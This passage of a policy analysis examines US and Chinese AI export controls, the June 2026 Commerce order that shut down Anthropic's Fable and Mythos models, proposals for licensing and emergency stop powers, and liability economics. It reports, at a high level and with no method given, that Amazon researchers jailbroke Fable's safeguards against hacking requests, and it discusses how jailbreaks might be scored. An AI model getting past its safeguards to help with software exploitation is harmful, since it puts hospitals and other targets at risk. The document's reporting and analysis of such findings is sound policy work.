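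The main objection is that Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. Some rent advanced chips in foreign data centers. According to Faisal, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that smugglers are bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China. Other companies make do with permitted chips, and Gupta and Reddie point to Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1. A company that has to smuggle, rent or economize probably still pays more for each model, so the controls may slow it even if they don't stop it.

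The record is less encouraging on whether export controls help the American lead grow. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, while chip controls were already in force. The gap might have closed even faster without the controls, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

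In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, according to *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated on December 3 that a newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. His comparison leaves out models that American companies have not released.

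The lag is longer for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimated in October that open-weight models trailed by about half a year. Such a delay is useful by itself, because if an American developer discovers that its new model can break into hospital systems, the hospitals have some months to repair the flaws before anyone can download an equally capable model. No one knows how much of that delay comes from chip controls.

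Opponents of AI regulation often cite fear of China. Abiri recounts that when Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI rules in 2025, the ban's supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race. A secure lead ought to weaken that argument and let regulators demand more. Abiri responds that many officials and companies value every month of extra speed more than any reduction in risk. People who think this way will not accept a delay, however large the lead is.

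Abiri also argues that well-designed rules often slow development only slightly, so regulators do not need a lead before they act. The evidence comes partly from companies' own reports and from research on environmental regulation, so it may not apply to a rule that holds back a finished model. Still, Illinois enacted its audit requirement in the same month that Kimi K3 came third in the rankings. The narrow lead did not stop the state's legislators, but they are not responsible for national security, and Congress might react differently.

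**Developers spend the time on safety.** This step is the weakest, because American developers' closest rivals are each other. The two model families ahead of Kimi K3 in July came from Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic had delayed a release by two months for more testing, OpenAI could have overtaken it, no matter how far behind the Chinese companies were. Chip controls may even speed up this contest, since chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China are available to American developers.

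A rule that delays all American developers equally would ease the problem, because none would fall behind another by complying. Export controls would give companies time, which the rule would make them use for safety. The two policies could plausibly reinforce each other this way, but the argument rests on reasoning about incentives, and it implies that the controls would do little for safety until the rule passes.

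### How scarcity could weaken domestic rules

The opposite argument starts from the same chip shortage. Developers who cannot buy enough good chips learn to train with fewer, help Chinese chipmakers catch up, and publish their models so that customers can run them on their own machines. Strong models then circulate without any American auditor having examined them.

Chinese developers have clearly become more efficient, but it is much less clear that the controls caused this. Gupta and Reddie present efficient training on permitted chips as a way around the controls and do not test what caused it. They also say the companies used common training techniques, which developers with plenty of chips use too. The earlier estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months draws largely on models from before October 2022, so rapid gains began before the controls.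 Scarcity probably gave Chinese developers a stronger reason to improve efficiency. To measure its effect, a researcher would need to compare them with similar developers who faced no controls, but all the leading Chinese companies have faced them.

More efficient training does not necessarily shrink the American lead. If a Chinese company publishes a method that halves the cost of training, American companies can use it too, and they have many more chips to use it on.

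The link to domestic chipmaking has a clearer mechanism. Most AI programmers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software, which makes it hard to switch to another company's chips. The Jamestown Foundation explains that when a developer publishes a model, Huawei and others can adapt their hardware to it directly. Washington can restrict chip sales but has no comparable control over the software written for Chinese chips.

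A chip shortage is only one possible reason to publish models. A company with too few chips to serve its customers benefits if they can run its models on their own chips, but Meta published its Llama models without such a shortage. According to the research firm Trivium China (2026), the Chinese government also has a political motive, because it sees open models as an advantage over the United States and intends to exploit that advantage.

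Once the model is public, domestic rules can do little to control it. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out that anyone can run it outside the developer's own app and adapt it. The developer then cannot watch for attacks on hospitals or cut off the attacker. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could suspend a developer's work on a model, but it could not delete the copies on other people's computers.

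If an audit leads an American developer to block hacking requests and an attacker switches to Kimi K3 as a result, harm has leaked. The leakage formula suggests the rate could be high, because copying a model costs almost nothing, so the foreign supply can expand at once.

Chip shortages may also make the foreign models less safe. Asia Society says the shortage limits safety evaluation as well as training and everyday use. A developer that has to choose between testing and training may well cut testing first.

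Export controls reinforce or weaken audits depending on how they affect the harm that audits cannot reduce. Suppose that expected harm in the United States is 100, with 80 from American models and 20 from foreign ones, and that audits halve only the harm from American models.

| Effect of export controls | Harm without audits | Harm with audits | Independent action predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 100 | 60 | |
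| Harm from foreign models halves | 90 | 50 | 54 |
| Harm from foreign models rises by half | 110 | 70 | 66 |

In the middle row, the controls reinforce the audits because each policy covers models that the other misses. In the bottom row, the two policies weaken each other, and adding the controls raises harm from 60 to 70. The numbers are invented. Which row is closer to the truth depends on what Chinese developers would have released if they had been able to buy all the chips they wanted.

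### China's draft controls

Beijing could reduce this leakage more directly than Washington can. On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry said one reason was to prevent misuse, including of systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. But the draft serves national advantage too. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, lists design methods for advanced AI chips among the restricted items. The draft would also ban exports of large models trained on the country's most sensitive data.

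The restrictions would cover a model's core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions: 10²⁶ operations of computation, 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or a place among the world's ten most capable models. These figures come from *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article on the draft (荣, 2026). The first condition uses the same number as the American laws, but a developer could not avoid the Chinese rule just by training more efficiently, because a model in the top ten would still be covered.

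The large exception is for technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. It would have these effects on four leading models:

| Model | Condition met | Published openly? | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | More than 2 trillion parameters | Yes | No |
| Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion parameters | Yes, in an open version | Not the open version |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Top ten, with 1.6 trillion parameters | Yes | No |
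| ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion parameters | No | Yes |

Baidu could keep selling access to its ERNIE model abroad, since the draft does not cover apps, websites or other online services, but it would need permission to install the model on a foreign customer's computers. Anyone abroad can already install Kimi K3. Restricting ERNIE more than Kimi K3 is backwards for safety, but the exception reflects the fact that no government can recall a model that people have downloaded.

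The draft therefore matters most for models that nobody has published yet. AsiaOne reports that exports of open-source technology would get simplified licensing, which suggests that officials could still review some new releases. In July, Chinese authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Trivium China noted that Washington was moving at the same time to limit the entry of Chinese open models. Leakage would weaken American audits less if Beijing held back the most dangerous models, but the draft would change little for American users if nearly every release were approved. The public comment period ended on November 15, and companies must register certain transfers in the meantime.

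Another kind of leakage helped prompt the draft. Manus, a company that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then announced plans to buy the company for $2 billion or more. The Chinese government blocked the purchase in April 2026. According to 荣, the case helped push Beijing toward formal rules on which technologies may leave the country.

### What the US defense bill would change

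The chip measures in the American defense bill address several of the workarounds that Chinese companies use. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed them on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes three parts:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** contains the 18-month ban on Blackwell sales. It also targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centers and gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
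- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad, which should make smuggling easier to detect.
- **The MATCH Act** concerns the machines that make chips. It would restrict sales and servicing of equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules.

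The Blackwell ban might change very little at first. Officials already presume they will deny licenses for chips that powerful, so the ban is redundant as long as they keep refusing. It becomes a backup if an administration changes its mind, as the present one did about the H200. The limits on remote access and chipmaking equipment could have more immediate effects because they cover other ways to get computing power.

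Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, however, said in November that older Nvidia chips needed no further export restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The bill strengthens both sides of the argument about how export controls affect domestic safety. A worse chip shortage could slow Chinese developers further, but it would also give them more reason to economize and to buy from Huawei. None of the provisions Faisal describes would stop an American from downloading a Chinese model.

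### Chips as leverage over foreign buyers

A government can also allow chip exports on the condition that the buyer meets security standards. The January 2026 rule does a little of this by requiring Chinese buyers to screen their own customers. An earlier plan, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025, would have sorted countries into tiers. Trusted allies would have had easy access to chips, rival countries almost none, and most others a quota. The framework also covered exports of trained models. Within four months, the Commerce Department said it would withdraw the framework, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy.

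Nvidia announced on November 30 that foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, must adopt software that can track the chips for US government audits, Faisal reports. Tracking a chip's location helps against smuggling, but it does not make the models running on the chip safer.

Stronger export conditions could directly support domestic rules. If a foreign data center had to protect stored models against theft, an American developer could rent chips there without undermining the security it promises in its safety framework.

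How much a seller can demand depends on the buyer's alternatives. If Nvidia's chips were worth $100 million more to a foreign company than the best substitute, the company would accept security measures costing up to that amount. If Huawei's chips improved and the difference fell to $30 million, Washington could require only $30 million worth of measures. A complete ban leaves no leverage, because the buyer gets no chips however well it behaves. The government therefore has to choose, country by country, between denying chips to slow a rival and selling them to influence how the buyer uses them.

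### Safety cooperation between the United States and China

Chip controls have not stopped the United States and China from talking about AI risk. The two governments have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI. The first major chip controls were by then almost four years old, and members of Congress were arguing about them while the two presidents met, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). President Xi Jinping had already raised the possibility of existential risk from AI in July and called for new laws and systems to monitor its dangers, Trivium China reported.

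The controls do cause friction. Beijing denounced the chip measures in the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains, Chow reported in July (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In October, China's commerce ministry objected to US sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). Wendy Cutler, a trade expert, warned that China's own draft export controls could bring retaliation from Washington (cited in China Money Network, *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology*, 2026). Without the US controls, the talks might have gone further, but they might also have achieved less, since a government that restricts chips has something to offer in return for safety commitments.

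Any serious agreement would need a way for each side to check that the other was keeping it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a small processor to each AI chip that could prove what the chip had done or enforce rules on what it may do. Each country could then verify that the other's large training runs followed agreed safety rules.

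Both countries would have to trust the device, and each might suspect the other of building in a secret weakness. One solution is to use two processors, one from each side, and lock the chip if their outputs differ. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they examine 1 in 1,000 and a cheat has altered 1,000, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

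With 100 altered devices, the chance of escaping detection falls to about 10 percent. Sampling therefore works better against a large secret training run, which needs many altered chips, than against model theft, which Aarne and Petrie think may need only one.

Export controls give Washington a reason to put the proposed devices on the chips it allows to be exported. They also give China a reason to make its own chips, which would carry the devices only if Beijing agreed.

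## Export controls used in place of a license

Substitution occurs when a government wants to stop something, has no law made for the purpose, and uses a law made for something else. That law's triggers, procedures and side effects may suit the new problem badly. Export law depends on who receives a product and where, whereas a license to release an AI model would depend on how dangerous the model is. No US law requires such a license, so when the Commerce Department wanted two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, it treated access to them as an export.

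### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model that is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company released Fable to the public with safeguards against hacking requests and limited Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work.

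Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else, and that they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Bessent. Officials were already uneasy. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, and Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 organizations that were not on a government-approved list.

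On the afternoon of June 12, Commerce Secretary Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff and foreign users within the US. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

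The government reversed itself in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations use Mythos again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, he dropped the license requirement for both models. In return, DW reported, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

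Anthropic had also trained a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

### What the two sides disputed

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and Anthropic disagreed first about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied that Amazon's researchers had only got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic ran the same tests on weaker models, including a Chinese one, several found the same flaws and every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the researchers had asked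 what any defender would ask.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and chose the reviewer. But Lutnick did not explain the specific threat in his letter. Anthropic also says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, later agreed that the company's safeguards were extremely strong, both before and after the fix.

The accounts of the warning differ too. One official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes and no details. Both could be true if the morning's talks were vague. Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix or withdraw the model, while a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release.

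Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve such a letter, as they do export licenses. So the order imposed a license requirement with less review than an ordinary license application.

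### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this provision before, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The other lets the department require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department can impose this requirement immediately by sending a private letter to one company, and had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

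The second provision fits the June order poorly, because it concerns particular countries and the order covered every foreigner. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) found no precedent for that. A more basic problem is that the model never leaves Anthropic's servers. A person who uses Fable sends a question over the internet and gets an answer. The Bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. In January the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

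Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares a model's answers to the machine-readable version of a program. Giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, even though an expert can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the original code from it. By that logic, each answer is not an export just because a foreign rival might copy the model by collecting its answers, though the government could argue otherwise.

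A better argument is that some answers may themselves be controlled information. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include instructions for a cyberattack. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all answers only if Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from safe ones, which was the fact in dispute. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. Another such order would face the same objections.

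### How a licensing law would have differed

The right-hand column shows what a licensing law for AI models would normally contain.

| | June 12 order | Licensing law |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | No published test for granting a license or lifting the order | Set in the law or in regulations |
| Notice | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account | Developers know before release that they must apply |
| Burden of proof | Officials assert a risk, then the company must apply for permission | The developer must show that the model is safe enough |
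| Appeal | Talks with the department; a customer sued | A hearing and court review, if Congress provides them |
| American users | Not covered, but lost access anyway | Covered |
| Use inside the company | Only by foreign employees | Covered, if the law says so |

The last two rows show that the trigger was a poor fit. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a British hospital could not. Rozenshtein pointed out that controls on foreign staff might also lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick's second letter removed that obstacle after two weeks.

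A licensing law would be no gentler in some ways, because it would make the developer prove its case before selling anything, and Congress could write criteria too vague to settle anything. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the missing criteria. They asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the flaw, and what would end the restrictions.

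Criteria for judging jailbreaks are at least possible, and Anthropic is drafting some with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The criteria would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. But a company that helps write the criteria has an interest in how jailbreaks of its own models are scored.

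### An unofficial license

The order also changed how developers respond to a voluntary program. On June 2, the White House set up a framework under which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The White House said the framework did not create mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Ten days later, developers learned from the order what might happen to a company that displeased officials. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not use the voluntary route.

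On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI might have agreed to this without the Fable order, so the timing is weak evidence that the order influenced it. Export powers still plausibly reinforced the voluntary program by giving companies a reason to join, as a legal minimum can support a voluntary pollution-reduction scheme. A person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime." An official said that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, which sets a capability threshold that nobody outside the government can look up.

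Amazon had told Anthropic about the flaw, as security researchers normally do, and a worldwide shutdown followed. Companies that expect the same outcome may test their partners' models less or keep quiet about what they find, though nobody has measured either effect.

### How licensing would affect the other instruments

Audits are probably the policy that licensing would strengthen most. Bullock noted that the Great American AI Act left it unclear what would happen after a bad audit report. If a developer could lose its license over such a report, it would have to act on the auditor's recommendations.

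Suppose, using invented numbers, that expected harm is 100 without either policy. Auditors find 60 percent of it, but developers fix only half of what the auditors find, so audits alone leave 70. A licensing office can insist on repairs but has few experts and finds only 20 percent, so licensing alone leaves 80. If the two policies acted independently, together they would leave 70 × 80 ÷ 100 = 56. If the office instead makes developers fix everything the auditors find, at most 40 remains, which is less than 56, so the policies reinforce each other. The gain would shrink if developers looked for more lenient auditors, which they would have more reason to do because a bad report would now block a product.

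Compute thresholds would also matter more under a license requirement, and every weakness in the threshold would weaken the license. When crossing 10²⁶ operations mainly means paperwork, few developers will redesign a model to avoid it. If crossing it meant waiting six months for permission, a developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations might well trim it by a tenth to stay below the threshold.

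New companies would find it harder to enter the market. A large developer can keep selling its older models while it waits, as Anthropic did in June, but a start-up with one model has no income until it gets a license. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", that is, of supporting rules because they would hold back competitors. Having fewer developers might reduce the pressure to release models first, but customers would also have fewer alternatives if a licensed model turned out to be unsafe.

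Developers might also treat approval as protection from blame. Once a regulator has approved a model, the developer has less reason to keep looking for faults, and it may cite the approval in court. Anthropic made a similar argument without any license when the government objected to Fable, pointing out that US officials had helped test its safeguards for weeks before release. That was a fair reply to the charge of carelessness, but it shows how quickly a company can use a regulator's involvement as a defense.

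### The case for and against licensing

Supporters of licensing can point out that a downloadable model can only be stopped before release. Developers also know far more about their models than officials do, which is a reason to make developers prove a model is safe instead of making the government prove it is dangerous.

In June, Washington stopped a model without a licensing law, so the absence of such a law does not free developers from licensing in practice. Rozenshtein concluded that if the government means to switch models on and off, Congress should set standards and a process for doing so. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blamed the episode on the lack of a standard way to evaluate models and the lack of a proportionate remedy when an evaluation finds a problem.

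Opponents doubt that a regulator could set a workable standard. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, so a rule that disqualified a model over a single narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all releases. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* made a similar point, arguing that all software has flaws that need patching and that finding one is not a national security crisis. Delaying a release is also dangerous, because defenders use these models to find flaws before attackers do, and attackers can turn to a foreign model that no American license covers.

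A government can also use licensing power to punish a company for political reasons. Before the June order, the administration had barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's models after a quarrel over military uses, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

The June case supports the last objection more than the others, but it is stronger evidence against letting officials decide without written rules than against licensing. A licensing office with published criteria and a duty to explain its decisions would find it harder to single out one company. It would still need a way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one, and in June the government and Anthropic disagreed about that even after seeing the same report.

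### Three proposals for stopping a model

Washington is now discussing powers that would let the government stop a model. These powers fall short of full licensing because a developer would not need permission to release a model. They differ mainly in what happens while the government and the developer are in dispute.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model first. Under the July text, which the Office of Rep. Trahan published as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the process would run as follows:

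1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. The order takes effect immediately and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
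3. To continue, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

A model could be offline for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to justify a renewal. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. The orders could cover use inside the company and could be limited to certain users or purposes.

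Under the Senate negotiators' draft, the government would also act first, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. Stan reported in September that the senators had not settled how much power the government should have. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026) relayed a later report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the deal on hold.

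Two days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had published a framework that would give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous releases, as Quartz (2026) reported. Under the draft bill Anthropic later circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

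Which order of events is better depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the chance that the model really is dangerous, D the expected damage for each day a dangerous model stays available, and C the daily cost of shutting off a safe one. Stopping first is better when:

p × D > (1 − p) × C

If D is 100 times C, officials should stop the model first whenever p is above about 1 percent. If D is only twice C, they should do so only when p is at least one-third. A model that might help to cause a pandemic is like the first case. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, Fable was closer to the second. The formula's weakness is that officials would estimate p themselves, using incomplete evidence and perhaps influenced by a grudge, which is why the time limits and the hearing matter.

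### What the exclusivity clause would have changed

The FRONTIER Act is also meant to prevent such substitution. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

If this clause had been law in June, whether it applied would have depended largely on why Lutnick acted. The government could have argued that it did not apply, because his letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence and did not mention a catastrophe of the kind the bill defines. Anthropic could have answered that the clause covers actions based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, and that the real fear was a devastating cyberattack. Sacks's talk of a cyber weapon would have supported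 that argument. A court might have ruled for either side.

If the clause did apply, Lutnick would have needed an emergency order. He would have had to state a preliminary basis for it, describe any fix that would end the danger, and either give Anthropic time to make that fix or explain in writing why he could not. He could have restricted only Fable's work on software flaws. He might have found it hard to call the risk catastrophic, because Anthropic considered the flaws minor. Anthropic also said that other models could find the flaws, but this would not necessarily have settled the matter, because the bill's exception for publicly accessible information requires a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

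Anthropic would also have lost some access to the courts, which could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. The 18-day shutdown was well within the 45-day limit, so a lawful emergency order could have kept Fable offline for just as long without a judge ever examining the evidence.

If the clause did not apply, it would have changed nothing, and a future Secretary could avoid it by citing foreign intelligence services again. To prevent this, Congress would have to either define the exclusive power by an order's effect on a model, regardless of the official's stated reason, or state in export law whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

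## Liability beside regulation

Victims can already sue AI developers in the United States, so audits, licenses or emergency orders there would operate alongside liability.

### When liability falls short

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows the risk, whether the company can pay, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

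AI developers usually know more about their models than regulators do, which is a reason to favor liability over regulation. A company that must pay for damage can fit its precautions to the risks it knows about, while an official who can't tell which companies are riskier has to set one rule for all of them. But regulators sometimes know more, for example from classified intelligence about people trying to build biological weapons.

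Liability works badly when a company can't pay or may never face a lawsuit. Once damages exceed everything a company owns, further harm costs it nothing. A company may also escape a lawsuit because victims can't trace the harm to it, or because each has lost too little to bother suing. An engineered pandemic could cost more than any developer could pay, and investigators might never learn which model, if any, had helped to cause it.

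Shavell argues in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012) that liability is cheaper to administer than regulation because courts examine a company's conduct only after harm occurs. That saving matters less for frontier AI, which has only a few developers to inspect.

Shavell also built *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company spends x on care, which lowers the chance of an accident, p(x). An accident does damage h, victims sue with probability q, and the company has assets of y. It chooses x to minimize:

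x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Under liability, a company that spends x on care has an expected cost of x plus the probability of an accident, p(x), times the probability that victims sue, times the smaller of the damage, h, and the company's assets. The expected cost to society is x + p(x) × h. The two costs are equal only if victims always sue and the company can pay in full. Otherwise the company spends too little on care.

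Suppose that an accident with a hospital product would do $100 million of damage and that victims always sue. The developer can choose among three levels of care (amounts in millions of dollars):

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Total cost to society | Developer's cost if it can pay 100 | Developer's cost if it can pay only 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 4 |
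| Medium | 3 | 5% | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| High | 6 | 1% | 7 | 7 | 6.4 |

A developer that can pay in full takes high care, which is also best for society, but one that can pay only 40 takes no care. For the poorer developer, a rule requiring medium care lowers the total cost from 10 to 8. A rich developer that expected victims to sue only 40 percent of the time would behave like the poorer one, because its expected payment would be the same.

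Requiring high care would be better still, but the regulator may not know that high care is worth the price. In Shavell's model, companies differ in how much damage they could do, and the regulator knows only the overall distribution. In his numerical example, damage is equally likely to be any amount from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best standard without liability requires $86.12 of care. Adding liability changes the best standard:

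| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better policy if used alone | Best standard beside liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Standard | $86.12 |

In the first two rows, the standard can be lower because the threat of a lawsuit makes the more dangerous companies do more than the standard requires. With a standard of $70, only companies that would do less than about $13,000 of damage have to change their behavior. In the last row, liability adds nothing because it is too weak to push any company above the standard.

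In a variation, the regulator also knows how dangerous the activity is in general, while the companies can only guess. If the danger is greater than they think, the best standard in the first row rises from $70 to $81. If the danger is smaller, the regulator should set no standard, because fear of lawsuits already makes companies too careful.

These results come from a model, but they matter for AI policy. A legislature may reasonably set a modest safety standard because it expects lawsuits to encourage further precautions. If it later limits those lawsuits, the standard will be too low.

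### When nobody knows what a court will demand

Shavell's argument for using both depends on companies that can't pay or may escape a lawsuit. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, gave a reason that applies even to a rich company that victims always sue. Under a negligence rule, the company has to guess where a court will draw the line between enough care and too little. Its expected cost is:

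cost of care + chance that the court finds the care inadequate × expected harm

Suppose the developer that can pay in full thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a court would require no special care, a 20 percent chance that it would require medium care, and a 40 percent chance that it would require high care. Its expected costs are:

- No care: 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6
- Medium care: 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- High care: 6 + 0 = 6

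It therefore chooses medium care, although high care is better for society. Now suppose a regulator makes medium care compulsory. The developer already complies, but it now knows that no court will accept less than medium care. The chance that a court will require only medium care is one-third, and the chance that it will require high care is two-thirds. Medium care now has an expected cost of 3 + 2/3 × 5 = 6.3, so the developer switches to high care.

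Expected harm is 10 with neither policy, 5 with either one alone, and 1 with both. If the policies acted independently, expected harm with both would be 2.5, so they reinforce each other. This result depends on how the developer interprets the rule. If it took the rule as a sign that courts would accept medium care, it would not change its level of care.

Uncertainty about the legal standard can also make companies too careful. When a company knows roughly how much care a court will require, it takes more than it should because a little extra may save it from paying all the damages. Kolstad and colleagues showed that a minimum standard makes this worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later found that the original argument needed an additional, mild assumption.

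AI developers probably face the kind of uncertainty that leads to too little care, because courts have hardly begun to decide what reasonable care means for them. In the 1980s, Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology with this uncertainty. The risk of death is another reason to use both liability and regulation, because no payment fully compensates the victim. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows in theory that combining them may be best for such risks when potential victims can also affect their own exposure.

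### How a compliance defense can make a standard backfire

A compliance defense frees a developer from liability if it did what the regulator required. Without this defense, victims can sue a developer even if it met those requirements.

With the defense, adding the medium-care standard backfires for a solvent developer, meaning one that can pay in full. The developer used to take high care at an expected cost of 7, but it can now take medium care for 3 and owe nothing for accidents. Expected harm rises from 1 to 5, and the total cost to society rises from 7 to 8.

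The effect on a whole industry depends on who is in it. With one solvent developer and one that can pay only 40, the results are:

| Policy | Solvent developer | Poor developer | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | High care | No care | 11 | 17 |
| Liability and a medium-care standard | High care | Medium care | 6 | 15 |
| The same with a compliance defense | Medium care | Medium care | 10 | 16 |
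| Liability and a high-care standard, with or without the defense | High care | High care | 2 | 14 |

Here the standard with a defense is still slightly better than liability alone, because it improves the poor developer's behavior. With three solvent developers for every poor one, it would be worse, with a total cost of 32 compared with 31 under liability alone.

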